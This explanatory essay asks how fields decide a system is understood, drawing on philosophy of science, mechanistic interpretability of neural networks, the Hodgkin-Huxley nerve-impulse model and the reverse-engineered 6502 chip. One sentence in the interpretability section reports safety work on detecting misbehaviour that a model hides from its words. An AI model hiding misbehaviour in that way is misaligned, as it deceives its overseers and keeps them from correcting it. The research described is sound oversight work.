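# How scientific fields decide a system is understood, and what this means for neural network interpretability

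## What it means to say that a system is understood

The standard for saying that a system is understood varies from field to field. An electrician will say she understands a doorbell if she can mend it. A physicist may want an equation, and a neuroscientist may want to know which cells do what. Philosophers of science have argued for decades over which standard is right, or whether any single one is. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognisers, have made this argument matter in practice.

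The people who make these networks can read every number inside them and still say they do not understand them. Engineers choose a network's general layout, and an automatic procedure then sets its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it does. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei wrote that when he and his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic look inside, they see "vast matrices of billions of numbers". He called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI companies were still saying much the same in September 2026, and that every leading laboratory had a team trying to work out what its own models were doing.

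Neural networks are called black boxes even though they are open to inspection. Jessica Thompson points out in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that researchers have access to all of a network's parameters and activity, and know exactly which mathematical function it computes. She reasons that if they still feel something is missing, they must want something beyond those facts. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, cites two theoretical neuroscientists, Gao and Ganguli, who knew such networks' full wiring, the behaviour of every unit, the learning rule and the whole training history. They concluded that they still lacked a meaningful understanding and had no benchmark for telling when they would have one. The lack of a benchmark is the more serious problem,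 because without one nobody can tell whether a piece of research has improved understanding.

### Six tests

In practice people apply at least six different tests, often without saying which. A pendulum clock is enough to tell them apart.

- Description test: a system counts as understood when someone has completely listed its parts and connections. The clock's owner has a drawing of every wheel, with a note of which teeth mesh with which.
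- Prediction test: it counts as understood when someone can accurately forecast its behaviour in new cases. The owner has noticed that the clock loses a minute a week in hot weather, and can say what it will show at the end of the next heatwave.
- Intervention test: it counts as understood when someone can forecast the effects of changing its parts, or can repair it. A repairer knows that raising the weight on the pendulum will make the clock run faster.
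- Replacement test: it counts as understood when someone can swap a part for one built from the explanation and the whole still works. The repairer works out how many teeth a lost wheel must have had, cuts a new one, and the clock keeps time.
- Construction test: it counts as understood when someone can build a working copy. An apprentice makes a second clock, and it runs.
- Intelligibility test: it counts as understood when a person can grasp an account of it and reason from that account without running the full calculation. Anyone who knows that metal lengthens with heat and that long pendulums swing slowly can see that the clock will lose time in summer.

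A person can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. The owner with her weather records may never have opened the clock's case. An apprentice who copies each wheel with callipers can end up with a working clock and no idea what half the wheels are for. Thompson repeats an old joke among modellers about this kind of success, that the best material model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. A trained neural network passes the description test as soon as it exists, which is why its makers' complaint sounds strange at first.

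### The biologist and the radio

The best-known attack on the description test is *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), by the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik. He worked on apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, at a time when researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it. A senior colleague had warned him that fields like his reach a stage where the more facts people learn, the less they understand. Lazebnik suspected a flaw in the method. His old mathematics teacher had advised trying an approach on a problem whose solution is already known, so he picked a broken transistor radio. It had about a hundred components, roughly as many as a reasonably complex signalling pathway in a cell.

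His imaginary biologists get funding to buy many identical working radios. They open them, sort the parts into families by shape and colour, and publish on whether changing the colours affects the music. Then they remove parts one at a time. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose removal silences the radio, and traces it to a long extendable rod, which he names the Most Important Component. A rival laboratory finds a graphite object that is also essential, and shows that the radio can play without the rod. The dispute ends when someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two parts the radio needs. Presumably the parts are two aerials and the switch is a waveband selector, which an engineer would have recognised immediately. Eventually the biologists have a catalogue of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal.

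Lazebnik then asks whether all this information would let the biologists repair the radio. Sometimes it would. They could replace a component that smells of burnt paint and is black instead of its usual red. But his radio, like a cell, also had tunable parts, and a radio can go silent because several of them are slightly out of adjustment. The biologists could not detect this from the parts' appearance or connections. A trained repairman could still fix the radio, and Lazebnik thinks the reason is language. Biologists draw a favourite protein in the middle of a page with arrows running to everything else. An engineer's circuit diagram follows fixed rules, so all engineers read it the same way, and it includes quantities they can calculate with, such as the capacitance of each capacitor. The diagram also lets readers recognise familiar modules, such as an amplifier, in a device they have never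 seen before.

Lazebnik applies the intervention test to biology in the form of repair, and claims that passing it requires a formal, quantitative description. The claim about repair is more convincing than precise, since his own example of a burnt component shows that some repairs need hardly any understanding. A better test is whether someone can repair faults that are not visible. The claim about formal description is harder to assess from a thought experiment about a radio. Engineers designed radios out of standard parts and already had a notation for them, and it is not clear that a cell can be divided into such parts. Lazebnik anticipated this objection and replied that a method that fails on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complicated one, and that people often call a system "complex" just because they do not yet understand it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording later carried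 out a real version of the experiment on a microprocessor.

### Marr's three levels

Even a perfect circuit diagram leaves out what a radio is for, which a repairman knows. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, the vision scientist David Marr (1982) made this kind of knowledge a separate level of explanation. In the 1950s and 1960s, physiologists had found single nerve cells with very specific responses, including cells in the frog's retina that fire at small dark moving objects and look very much like bug detectors. Marr had shared the excitement about these findings, but he became disappointed with how little they explained. He gave the example of a hypothetical "grandmother cell", which fires only when one's grandmother comes into view. Finding it would establish that the cell exists, but would not explain why the brain has such a cell or how it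 could be built out of other cells, and would not help anyone program a computer to recognise a grandmother.

Marr explained his alternative with a supermarket cash register. The top level of explanation is what the machine computes and why. It adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, splitting them into two piles and paying for each should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr says that these four rules define addition, but they also allow cubing the prices, summing the cubes and taking the cube root. A fifth rule, that any number of one-cent sweets should cost that number of cents, leaves only addition when prices are in whole cents. The extra rule does not change Marr's method, which is to derive what the machine must compute from the job it has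 to do, without opening it.

The next level down, representation and algorithm, covers how the machine writes its numbers and the steps it uses to combine them. A register might use decimal numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum passes nine. If it used binary numerals instead, the steps would differ but the totals would be the same. The lowest level is the physical implementation, in cogs or transistors. A child adding on paper may be following the same algorithm as the register, though they have no hardware in common. Marr's other example, a machine made of Tinkertoys (a wooden construction set), plays noughts and crosses by a standard method that never loses.

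Marr thought that understanding a device completely requires understanding it at all three levels. The levels constrain each other only loosely, so knowledge of one is a poor guide to the others, and a question asked at the wrong level gets a useless answer. For example, a complete list of a cash register's transistors describes the bottom level but does not explain why a shop wants the machine to add.

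### Mechanisms and intelligibility

Philosophers of science have mostly taken two approaches to this question. One group, prominently including Carl Craver, thinks that explaining something in biology means describing its mechanism: the parts, what they do, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. In the clock, the mechanism consists of the falling weight, the toothed wheel it drives, and the swinging pendulum that lets the wheel advance one tooth at a time. Not every part of an object belongs to the mechanism for a given phenomenon. The clock's painted face, for example, doesn't help it keep time. For Craver, a part belongs if experiments show that changing it changes the phenomenon, and that setting the phenomenon going changes what the part does. A mechanistic explanation must therefore pass the intervention test.

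On this view, an explanation is good because it is true of the system, regardless of how anyone feels about it. In a passage that Thompson quotes, Craver writes that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding".

Henk de Regt's criterion, which he takes from a remark by the physicist Werner Heisenberg, is that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing the exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures the gas in a sealed container as a crowd of flying molecules sees at once that heating it makes the molecules hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise. They need the equation only to work out how much it rises.

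Whether a theory is intelligible in de Regt's sense depends on people's training and the tools of their time, so a theory that baffles one generation may be clear to the next. Thompson stresses that intelligibility does not guarantee truth, since a person can fully grasp a wrong theory and use it with ease. Following de Regt, she distinguishes the feeling of having understood, the ability to use a theory, and the understanding of the phenomenon itself. De Regt regards the ability to use a theory as necessary for understanding the phenomenon, but nobody in this debate thinks it is sufficient. The intelligibility test therefore always needs a separate test of whether the theory is correct.

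### Whether prediction is enough

Some scientists would count successful prediction alone as understanding a system. Chirimuuta cites the neuroscientist Garrett Stanley, who proposes that his field understands the neural code if researchers can record from neurons and use the recording to predict what is happening in the outside world or what the animal is about to do. The idea has a precedent in the philosophy of Carl Hempel, who held that an explanation gives understanding by showing that the event was to be expected, given the laws and the circumstances. Stanley's criterion is also practical because two laboratories can agree on whether it has been met.

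De Regt and his co-author Dennis Dieks take the other side, using the example of an oracle, a box that correctly predicts every observation but gives no hint of how it does so. They deny that the box would be a scientific theory, because scientists want to grasp how the predictions come about and to develop a feel for what follows in a concrete situation. The question has since arisen for a real system, AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

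Chirimuuta argues that the goals of prediction and understanding have begun to conflict in neuroscience. Her example is how engineers decode intended arm movements from the motor cortex to control robotic limbs. The dominant method for nearly three decades treats each neuron as having a preferred direction. The neuron fires fastest when the arm is about to move in that direction, and its rate falls off with the cosine of the angle between the preferred direction and the actual one. To decode a movement, engineers draw an arrow for each neuron in its preferred direction, with a longer arrow for faster firing, and add up the arrows. Anybody can reason with this method, for example to predict that removing the neurons that prefer leftward movement will make the decoded movement veer to the right. Yet the method rests on assumptions that researchers now believe are false, including that preferred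 directions are spread evenly. Later decoders built from neural networks predict much better, but nobody can reason with them in this way. Chirimuuta holds that even if someone wrote out a trained network's equations by hand, they would have too many terms for a person to understand much from them.

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Barnaby Crook and Kästner reply that she conflates understanding a model with using it to understand the brain, which was the researchers' goal. A model that is hard to understand may still help with that goal. On their account, people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they can roughly predict it without exact calculation, answer a broad range of questions about it, and intervene on it or at least describe how one would. A complicated network could improve all of these abilities if researchers do the work of interpreting it. This seems right as an objection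 to a trade-off in principle. But it does not defend the oracle, because Crook and Kästner claim only that complex models can confer understanding where interpreting them is feasible.

There is also a practical reason to want more than prediction. The Transmitter's *Trading places* gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels in the brain, but can also cause side effects such as headaches. A program might learn to predict accurately from patients' headaches how much their other symptoms will improve. If the patients then take a painkiller, the predictions will fail, because the headaches will go away while the benefit of L-DOPA remains. Someone who knew about the dopamine would expect this. A predictor that has passed every test so far may rely on a similar link, and its record alone will not reveal it.

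### What a trained network is

A neural network is made up of many simple calculations. Each unit, or neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next. The weights and biases, called parameters, stay fixed while the network is in use, while the activations change with every input.

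A network small enough to compute in one's head has two inputs, each 1 if its switch is on and 0 if off. Neuron A adds the two inputs. Neuron B adds them, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is A minus twice B.

| Switches | Neuron A | Neuron B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both on | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Nine parameters describe this network completely: two weights and a bias for each of the two hidden neurons and for the output. A person could memorise all nine without noticing the pattern in the table, where the output is 1 when exactly one switch is on, as with a hallway light that has a switch at each end. The statement "Neuron B detects that both switches are on, and cancels the output" explains the network, but it is not one of the nine parameters.

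A real network's parameters are set by training rather than by hand, and they usually start out random. The training procedure runs the network on an example, measures how wrong the output is with a single number called the loss, and calculates for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for an enormous number of examples. A language model, the kind of network inside a chatbot, is trained mostly to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast quantity of text. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) separates what programmers specify before training, such as the number of layers and the learning rule, from the structure that training produces. The makers know the first thoroughly because they wrote it. When they say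 they do not understand their models, they mean the learned structure. Amodei credits his colleague Chris Olah with the saying that such systems are grown more than they are built.

### What an interpretability claim looks like

Mechanistic interpretability research explains trained networks by identifying their internal mechanisms. Researchers making a claim in this field usually name a part of a network, say what it does, and give evidence. Olah's team at OpenAI set out the founding ideas in 2020, and *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* lists three. The first is that networks represent features, which are properties of the input or of the computation, such as "there is a wheel here". The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which carry out particular computations. The third is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. The team called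 these claims speculative. Amodei describes an early example of a circuit in an image model, in which a car detector combines activity in wheel detectors below the body of the car with other visual signals.

Kästner and Crook describe a case in which studying a network's neurons explained a puzzling failure. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, classified an apple as a phone when researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing had not led anyone to expect this. Inside CLIP, researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in other cases.

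The evidence for a claim about a part may be a record of which inputs excite it. The evidence is stronger when researchers also intervene, either by silencing the part (called ablation, or a lesion in biology) or by amplifying it. Ablating neuron B in the two-switch network makes the output wrong only when both switches are on, as the explanation implies. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its language models, the model began mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. In another study that Amodei describes, researchers traced how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with one for "capital" activates one for Austin. Experiments on single parts are limited because parts can act in combination. The Transmitter notes that in the worst case the number of interventions needed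 to understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons; a hundred neurons have more than 10³⁰ subsets that one might silence.

Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it matches what the network actually computes. An explanation can be faithful for some inputs but not others. If both inputs of the two-switch network are set to 0.5, the output is 1, even though neither switch is on. The explanation "exactly one switch is on" is therefore faithful when the inputs are 0 or 1, but false when both are 0.5. A claim about a real network should also come with a statement of where it holds, and researchers have proposed standards that would require this and more.

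Researchers have not settled which parts of a network the claims should be about. Many neurons, the obvious candidates, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, which mostly mean nothing until they combine. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over many neurons and uses each neuron for many features. If this is right, researchers must first separate the features. They commonly do so by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express each set of activations as a combination of a few items from a long list.

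In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed the evidence that individual neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. The most famous example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks that researchers, himself included, misread it. He argues that the neuron responds to a V shape that the two share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons in language models are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. It tests its descriptions partly by using them to predict when a neuron will fire. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more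 than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

Cammarata and Hilton could both be right about the facts, since describing what makes a neuron fire falls far short of explaining what the whole network does with it. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed for that larger explanation. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the team had shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

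## The nerve impulse: equations a field accepted as an explanation

A nerve cell sends signals along its fibre, the axon, as brief electrical pulses called nerve impulses or action potentials. At rest, the inside of the axon is 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During an impulse, the voltage rises to about +35 millivolts and falls back within a few milliseconds. In *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction* (1952), the Cambridge physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley gave equations for calculating the pulse's shape and speed. Physiologists have taught these equations ever since as the explanation of the impulse, although Hodgkin and Huxley warned in the paper against reading too much into them. Philosophers still disagree about how seriously to take that warning.

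### The voltage clamp

The impulse depends on ions, atoms that carry an electric charge. Sodium ions are more concentrated outside the axon and potassium ions inside, so when the membrane lets them through, sodium tends to flow in and potassium out. In 1939, Kenneth Cole and Howard Curtis found that the membrane conducts electricity far better during an impulse than at rest, but they did not identify which ions carry the current.

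During a nerve impulse, the voltage across the membrane affects how easily ions cross it, the flow of ions is a current, and the current changes the voltage. Because these all change at once, watching more impulses would not have helped much. The voltage clamp breaks this loop. Hodgkin and Huxley threaded a wire electrode along the inside of the squid's giant axon, which is about half a millimetre across, and connected it to an amplifier that supplied whatever current would hold the voltage at a chosen level. They could then jump the voltage to a new value and measure the current through the membrane while the voltage stayed fixed, which also kept the axon from firing.

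When Hodgkin and Huxley raised the voltage, current flowed inwards for a moment and then outwards. They replaced the sodium in the surrounding seawater with choline, which cannot cross the membrane, and the inward current disappeared. They treated the remaining current as the potassium current and subtracted it from the original record to get the sodium current. Potassium conductance (the ease with which potassium crosses) rose after a delay and stayed high for as long as the voltage did. Sodium conductance rose quickly and then fell while the voltage was still high, which physiologists call inactivation. Hodgkin and Huxley did all these experiments in about a month in the summer of 1949, according to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini, 2025).

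### The membrane equation

Their main equation adds up the currents through a square centimetre of membrane:

I = C dV/dt + gK n⁴ (V − VK) + gNa m³h (V − VNa) + gL (V − VL)

Here I is the total current, and V is how far the voltage has moved from its resting value. The four terms are:

- C dV/dt, the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor. It flows only while the voltage is changing.
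- gK n⁴ (V − VK), the potassium current. The constant gK is the largest conductance the membrane can offer to potassium, and n⁴ is the fraction of it available at that moment. The bracket is the driving force, the distance from the voltage at which potassium would stop flowing.
- gNa m³h (V − VNa), the sodium current, which has the same structure except that m turns the conductance on and h turns it off.
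- gL (V − VL), a small leak of chloride and other ions.

The four variables are V, n, m and h. The last three range from 0 to 1, and each obeys an equation of the same form, for example dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn. The rate α pushes n towards 1 and the rate β pushes it towards 0, and both depend only on the voltage at that instant. Raising the voltage increases m and n and decreases h, but m responds much faster than the other two.

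The fourth power is there because potassium conductance rises with a delay but falls without one. When n is halfway between 0 and 1, n⁴ is only about 0.06, so the conductance has barely started to rise if n is climbing from 0, and has already lost most of its value if n is falling from 1. The fourth power also makes the conductance very sensitive to voltage. In one axon, n was 0.315 at rest, which gives 1% of the maximum conductance, and it settled at 0.953 after a rise of 100 millivolts, which gives 82%.

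The model easily passes the intelligibility test, because anyone can follow an impulse through its equations without solving them. A small shock raises the voltage, and m rises almost at once. Sodium enters, raising the voltage and m further. Meanwhile h is falling and n is rising, so the sodium current shuts off and potassium flows out, bringing the voltage back down. For a few milliseconds afterwards, n is still high and h still low, so a second shock fails to start an impulse. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* summarises this as "fast sodium in, slow potassium out", and points out that a person can keep a theory with so few variables in mind.

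### Predicting one experiment from another

The model was convincing because Hodgkin and Huxley fitted its equations and constants entirely to voltage-clamp records, in which no impulse can occur. They then calculated what an axon would do without the clamp, and changed nothing to improve the match with real impulses. According to the Physiological Society's *Hodgkin and Huxley's modelling of the action potential*, this took over a million calculations on a hand-cranked machine, which is why three years passed between the last experiments and publication.

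The speed of the impulse was especially laborious to calculate. A steadily travelling impulse has the same shape at every point along the fibre, so Hodgkin and Huxley could replace an equation in space and time with one in time alone. The new equation contained the unknown speed, so they had to guess a value and work forward in small steps. If the guess was too low, the calculated voltage grew towards infinity in one direction, and if it was too high, in the other. Only the right speed brought the voltage back to rest after the pulse. For a fibre whose radius, internal resistance and membrane capacity they had measured, they calculated a speed of 18.8 metres per second, about 11% below the measured speed of 21.2 metres per second.

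The calculated impulse also had roughly the right height, shape and duration. Its peak conductance was between 31 and 53 millimhos per square centimetre, depending on conditions, while Cole and Curtis's 1939 measurements implied about 40. More surprisingly, the equations reproduce anode break, in which an axon fires after an experimenter holds its voltage below the resting level and then releases it. This happens because holding the voltage down lowers n and raises h, so on release the potassium current is too weak to oppose the sodium current.

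However, the calculated peaks were too sharp, mainly because the potassium conductance rose too early, a flaw Hodgkin and Huxley had knowingly accepted to keep the equations simple. The calculated exchange of potassium ions during each impulse was also too large, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

I think the best way to read the agreement is as evidence that nothing else is needed.

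If another process had helped produce the impulse, equations fitted without it would probably have failed to predict the impulse once the voltage clamp was off. The agreement between the predicted and recorded impulses is much weaker evidence about what happens inside the membrane, because other equations that described the same currents equally well would probably have predicted the same impulse.

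### What Hodgkin and Huxley would and would not claim

Hodgkin and Huxley themselves warned near the end of the paper that their success did not show the equations to be "anything more than an empirical description" of how permeability changes over time. But in the next paragraph they considered it established that fairly simple changes in permeability in response to voltage were "a sufficient explanation" of the wide range of phenomena they had calculated.

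The warning concerned a physical picture they had used in building the equations. In this picture, potassium could cross the membrane only where four charged particles had all moved into position. If n is the chance that any one particle is in place, n⁴ is the chance that all four are. For sodium, three particles would open the way and a fourth could block it. They thought this picture was unlikely to be correct. They had reason to be careful, because their earlier hypothesis, in which a charged carrier molecule ferried sodium across, had matched some of the data but implied a large outward current before the inward one, which did not appear in the clamp records.

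Hodgkin and Huxley were more confident that changes in sodium conductance depended on something with a large charge moving within the membrane. A change of only 4 millivolts could multiply the conductance by about 2.7, and they saw no other way to explain such steepness. The moving charge would itself be a current, but they had not detected one, so they reasoned that it could hardly be more than a few per cent of the sodium current.

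### The search for channels

The 1952 papers never mention ion channels, the protein pores that biologists now know the ions pass through. Many physiologists resisted the idea well into the 1970s. Catacuzzeno and colleagues recount that a session chair at a 1966 Biophysical Society meeting tried to ban the word "channel", then allowed Clay Armstrong and Bertil Hille to use it "provided it did not imply any mechanism".

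Armstrong's experiments on potassium supplied some of the early evidence that ions cross the membrane through pores. He put a molecule with a long, greasy tail inside the axon and found that the potassium current started normally and then died away, as if the molecule had entered an open pore and plugged it. Raising the potassium concentration outside cleared the block faster. That makes sense if incoming ions knock the molecule out of the pore, but it is hard to explain if a carrier moves the ions across.

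In 1973, researchers recorded the small currents that Hodgkin and Huxley had predicted, now called gating currents. In the squid axon they were about 2% of the peak sodium current. This confirmed that charge moves when the membrane changes its permeability, but the details did not fit the 1952 picture. Catacuzzeno and Franciolini (2022), in *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels*, explain that a particle hopping between two positions should give a current that starts instantly and decays exponentially. The recorded currents took time to rise and decayed in several stages. Hodgkin and Huxley had also estimated that about six elementary charges must move to open the path for sodium, but later measurements gave 12 or more.

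Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann next recorded from single channels. They pressed a fine glass pipette against frog muscle, isolating a patch of membrane so small that it might hold only one active channel, and saw the current jump abruptly on and off. Those channels respond to a chemical signal rather than to voltage. More direct evidence for the nerve impulse came in 1980, when Sigworth and Neher recorded the same abrupt steps from single sodium channels. Each channel opened and closed at random, but the sum of several hundred records was a smooth curve like the current through a whole cell.

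Biologists determined the sodium channel's amino-acid sequence in 1984, and X-ray structures of voltage-gated channels followed in the 2000s. The sodium channel has four similar sections, each with a positively charged segment that moves when the voltage changes. Potassium channels have four separate subunits. Catacuzzeno and Franciolini call the match between these four subunits and n⁴ a remarkable prediction. The match is less impressive than it looks, since the 1952 paper says that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better but was not worth the complication.

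### Did the 1952 model explain the impulse?

Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, argues that the equations alone did not explain the nerve impulse. He compares them to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted where the planets would appear using epicycles that nobody had to believe were real. Similarly, he argues, the variables n, m and h reproduced the changes in conductance without showing how the membrane produces them. He quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk, who said that lookup tables could have served just as well.

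Craver also denies that deriving the impulse from physical laws is enough to explain it. An equation relating a pendulum's length to its period lets us calculate either one from the other, but only the length is a cause. He grants that Hodgkin and Huxley knew more than they put in the equations, and that this background knowledge was a partial explanation, or "sketch". On his account, the sketch became an explanation once researchers discovered how channels work.

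Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, replies that the model left out molecular detail on purpose. In his view it explains how a whole cell's behaviour arises from many small gates, each either open or shut and acting independently. For that purpose it doesn't matter what the gates look like. He notes that single-channel recordings confirmed this picture without any information about molecular structure. This is a good account of why the model lasted, but Levy probably credits Hodgkin and Huxley with too much. He says they ruled out carriers, but their paper rejects one detailed version and explicitly leaves the general possibility open.

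Another reply is that the model makes causal claims, some of which were wrong. *Potential Controversies* (Pence, 2017) gives the example of sodium inactivation. The equations imply that voltage acts directly on the inactivating particle, but later experiments indicated that it does not. A mere summary of data could not have been wrong about this. Pence suggests that the two sides want different things explained. Hodgkin and Huxley explained the impulse if it is the voltage spike that physiologists had studied since the nineteenth century, but they only sketched an explanation if it includes the molecular events in the membrane.

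The comparison with Ptolemy seems wrong for the main equation but fair for parts of the rest. Hodgkin and Huxley removed the sodium current by changing the seawater, whereas no astronomer could remove one of Ptolemy's circles and watch a planet change course. The terms for sodium and potassium describe real currents that experimenters can alter separately, so the model passes the intervention test for changes in ion concentration or applied current. It doesn't predict the effects of other interventions. When researchers later replaced charged amino acids in the sodium channel's moving segment, the channel became less sensitive to voltage, which no one could have derived from n, m and h.

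The dispute continues. In *Is the Hodgkin-Huxley Model an Incomplete Explanation of the Action Potential?*, Singam and Saraswat side with Craver. They argue that a complete explanation must contain every detail needed to control the impulse, which is a demanding standard. Pence observes that biologists still use "conformational change" in the sodium channel much as Hodgkin and Huxley used "inactivation", to name a step they cannot fully describe.

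### What was settled, and when

The 1952 paper convinced most physiologists that voltage-dependent changes in the membrane's permeability to sodium and potassium are enough to produce the impulse. The paper's own claim covered only short-term responses in the isolated squid axon. The Nobel committee honoured this work in 1963, for discoveries about "the ionic mechanisms" of excitation and inhibition, before anyone had recorded from a channel. But Time (1963) reported that no group of researchers could yet fully explain how nerves transmit impulses, and the electrophysiologist Ichiji Tasaki kept arguing that large molecules in the membrane switched between two stable states, with no need for channels.

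Researchers took longer to settle how the ions cross the membrane. It was unclear whether sodium and potassium took separate routes until researchers found poisons that blocked one current but not the other. Single-channel recordings then showed that the smooth conductances in the 1952 equations were the sum of many channels opening and closing abruptly. When Neher and Sakmann received the Nobel Prize in 1991, the committee said that their technique had "conclusively established" that ion channels exist.

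## The 6502 microprocessor: a system whose workings are fully known

In 1975, MOS Technology released the 6502, a microprocessor, which is the chip that carries out a computer's instructions. Engineers know both its parts and how they work together, whereas physiologists had equations for the nerve impulse decades before anyone recorded from an ion channel. The Apple II, the Atari 2600 games console and the Nintendo Entertainment System all used the 6502 or a close variant. It has only 3,510 transistors, not counting about a thousand that just hold wires at a high voltage. Two neuroscientists later used it to test their field's methods, because they could check the results against how the chip is known to work.

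### Recovering the chip

By 2009, many programmers knew the 6502's instruction set, the list of commands it can execute, but hardly anyone outside the original design team knew how the silicon carried them out. The designers had drawn the chip by hand, and their paper designs were long gone, according to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* (Cox, 2011). Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman started a project called Visual6502 to recover the design from the chips themselves.

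*Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (James, Silverman and Silverman, 2010) describes how the team mapped the 6502. They dissolved the casing in hot sulfuric acid, took 72 photographs of the bare chip through a microscope, and stitched them into one image. Then they stripped the chip down to its lowest layer and photographed it again. James spent about a month of his spare time tracing the outline of every feature in every layer. The team had tried to automate the tracing, but correcting the software's mistakes was more work than drawing the shapes by hand.

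After that, the team needed only simple geometric rules. Wherever a certain kind of wire crosses a strip of conducting silicon, the crossing is a transistor, and the voltage on the wire determines whether current can flow along the strip. A program applied rules like this to the traced shapes and produced a netlist, a list of all the transistors and what each one connects to. The team made 8 errors in more than 20,000 components and caught them all while still tracing. James, Silverman and Silverman (2010) wrote in the slides for their talk that they had got a working chip "without having to know a thing about CPU instructions". They also wrote that there was no guesswork, which is a slight exaggeration. They couldn't photograph the layer that marks out the voltage-holding transistors, so they inferred 1,018 of those transistors from the rest of the circuit.

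To run the netlist, the team wrote a simulator that treats each transistor as a perfect switch. It ignores resistance and delays, and it handles stored charge crudely. When two isolated stretches of circuit become connected, the one with more components sets the voltage, a rule that Visual 6502's *F.A.Q* calls "completely non-physical". The team then recovered the Atari's video chip in the same way and connected the two chips in simulation. Ordinary software supplied the game program and the memory, and switched the clock input on and off. By July 2010, the simulated chips were drawing frames of Space Invaders.

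Running a game is better evidence here than it would be for an ordinary emulator. Programmers usually write emulators from a chip's documentation, so a working game mostly shows that the programmer followed the documentation correctly. The Visual6502 simulator contained no information about instructions, so it could draw the right picture only if a great many traced transistors switched at the right moments. Cox concluded that the map was "probably (very close to) correct". He was right to hedge, because a game uses only part of a chip. Later experiments showed that almost half of the transistors could be stuck on and all three games tested would still draw their first frame, so tracing errors in those parts might have gone unnoticed unless someone ran the games for longer.

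The netlist passed the description test and, in software, the construction test, but producing it did not show its makers how the chip worked. Other people then worked that out by studying the netlist. In a December 2010 talk, Michael Steil used the circuit to explain undocumented features of the 6502. NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/MOS 6502* lists other results, including a table of all 256 possible instruction codes and a description of the part of the chip that decodes them.

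### From transistor to instruction

Engineers explain the chip in layers. The lowest layer is the transistor, a switch with three terminals. A high voltage on one terminal connects the other two. To make a NAND gate, an engineer puts two transistors in series between an output wire and ground, and adds a pull-up, a component that keeps the wire at a high voltage unless something connects it to ground. The output is then low only when both transistors are on. If high voltage stands for 1 and low voltage for 0, a four-line table gives the gate's output for every pair of inputs, and engineers can ignore the voltages from then on.

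A handful of gates make a one-bit adder, which adds two binary digits and a carry from the column to the right. Its sum digit is 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1, and it passes on a carry when at least two of them are. Eight of these adders in a row can add two bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. For example, 3 + 1 is 011 + 001 in binary. The rightmost adder receives 1 and 1, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. The next receives 1, 0 and the carried 1, so it does the same. The third receives only the carried 1, so it outputs 1. The result is 100, or 4.

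The row of adders belongs to the arithmetic logic unit, which does the chip's calculations. Registers are small stores that hold one byte each, and the most important is the accumulator, where the results of calculations go. The chip repeats a cycle of fetching an instruction from memory, decoding it and carrying it out, and it does this millions of times in a game. The number 105, for instance, is the instruction to add the next byte in memory to the accumulator, along with any carry left over from an earlier sum. When the chip fetches 105, the decoder switches on the control signals that connect the accumulator and the new byte to the adders, and then the signals that send the answer back to the accumulator.

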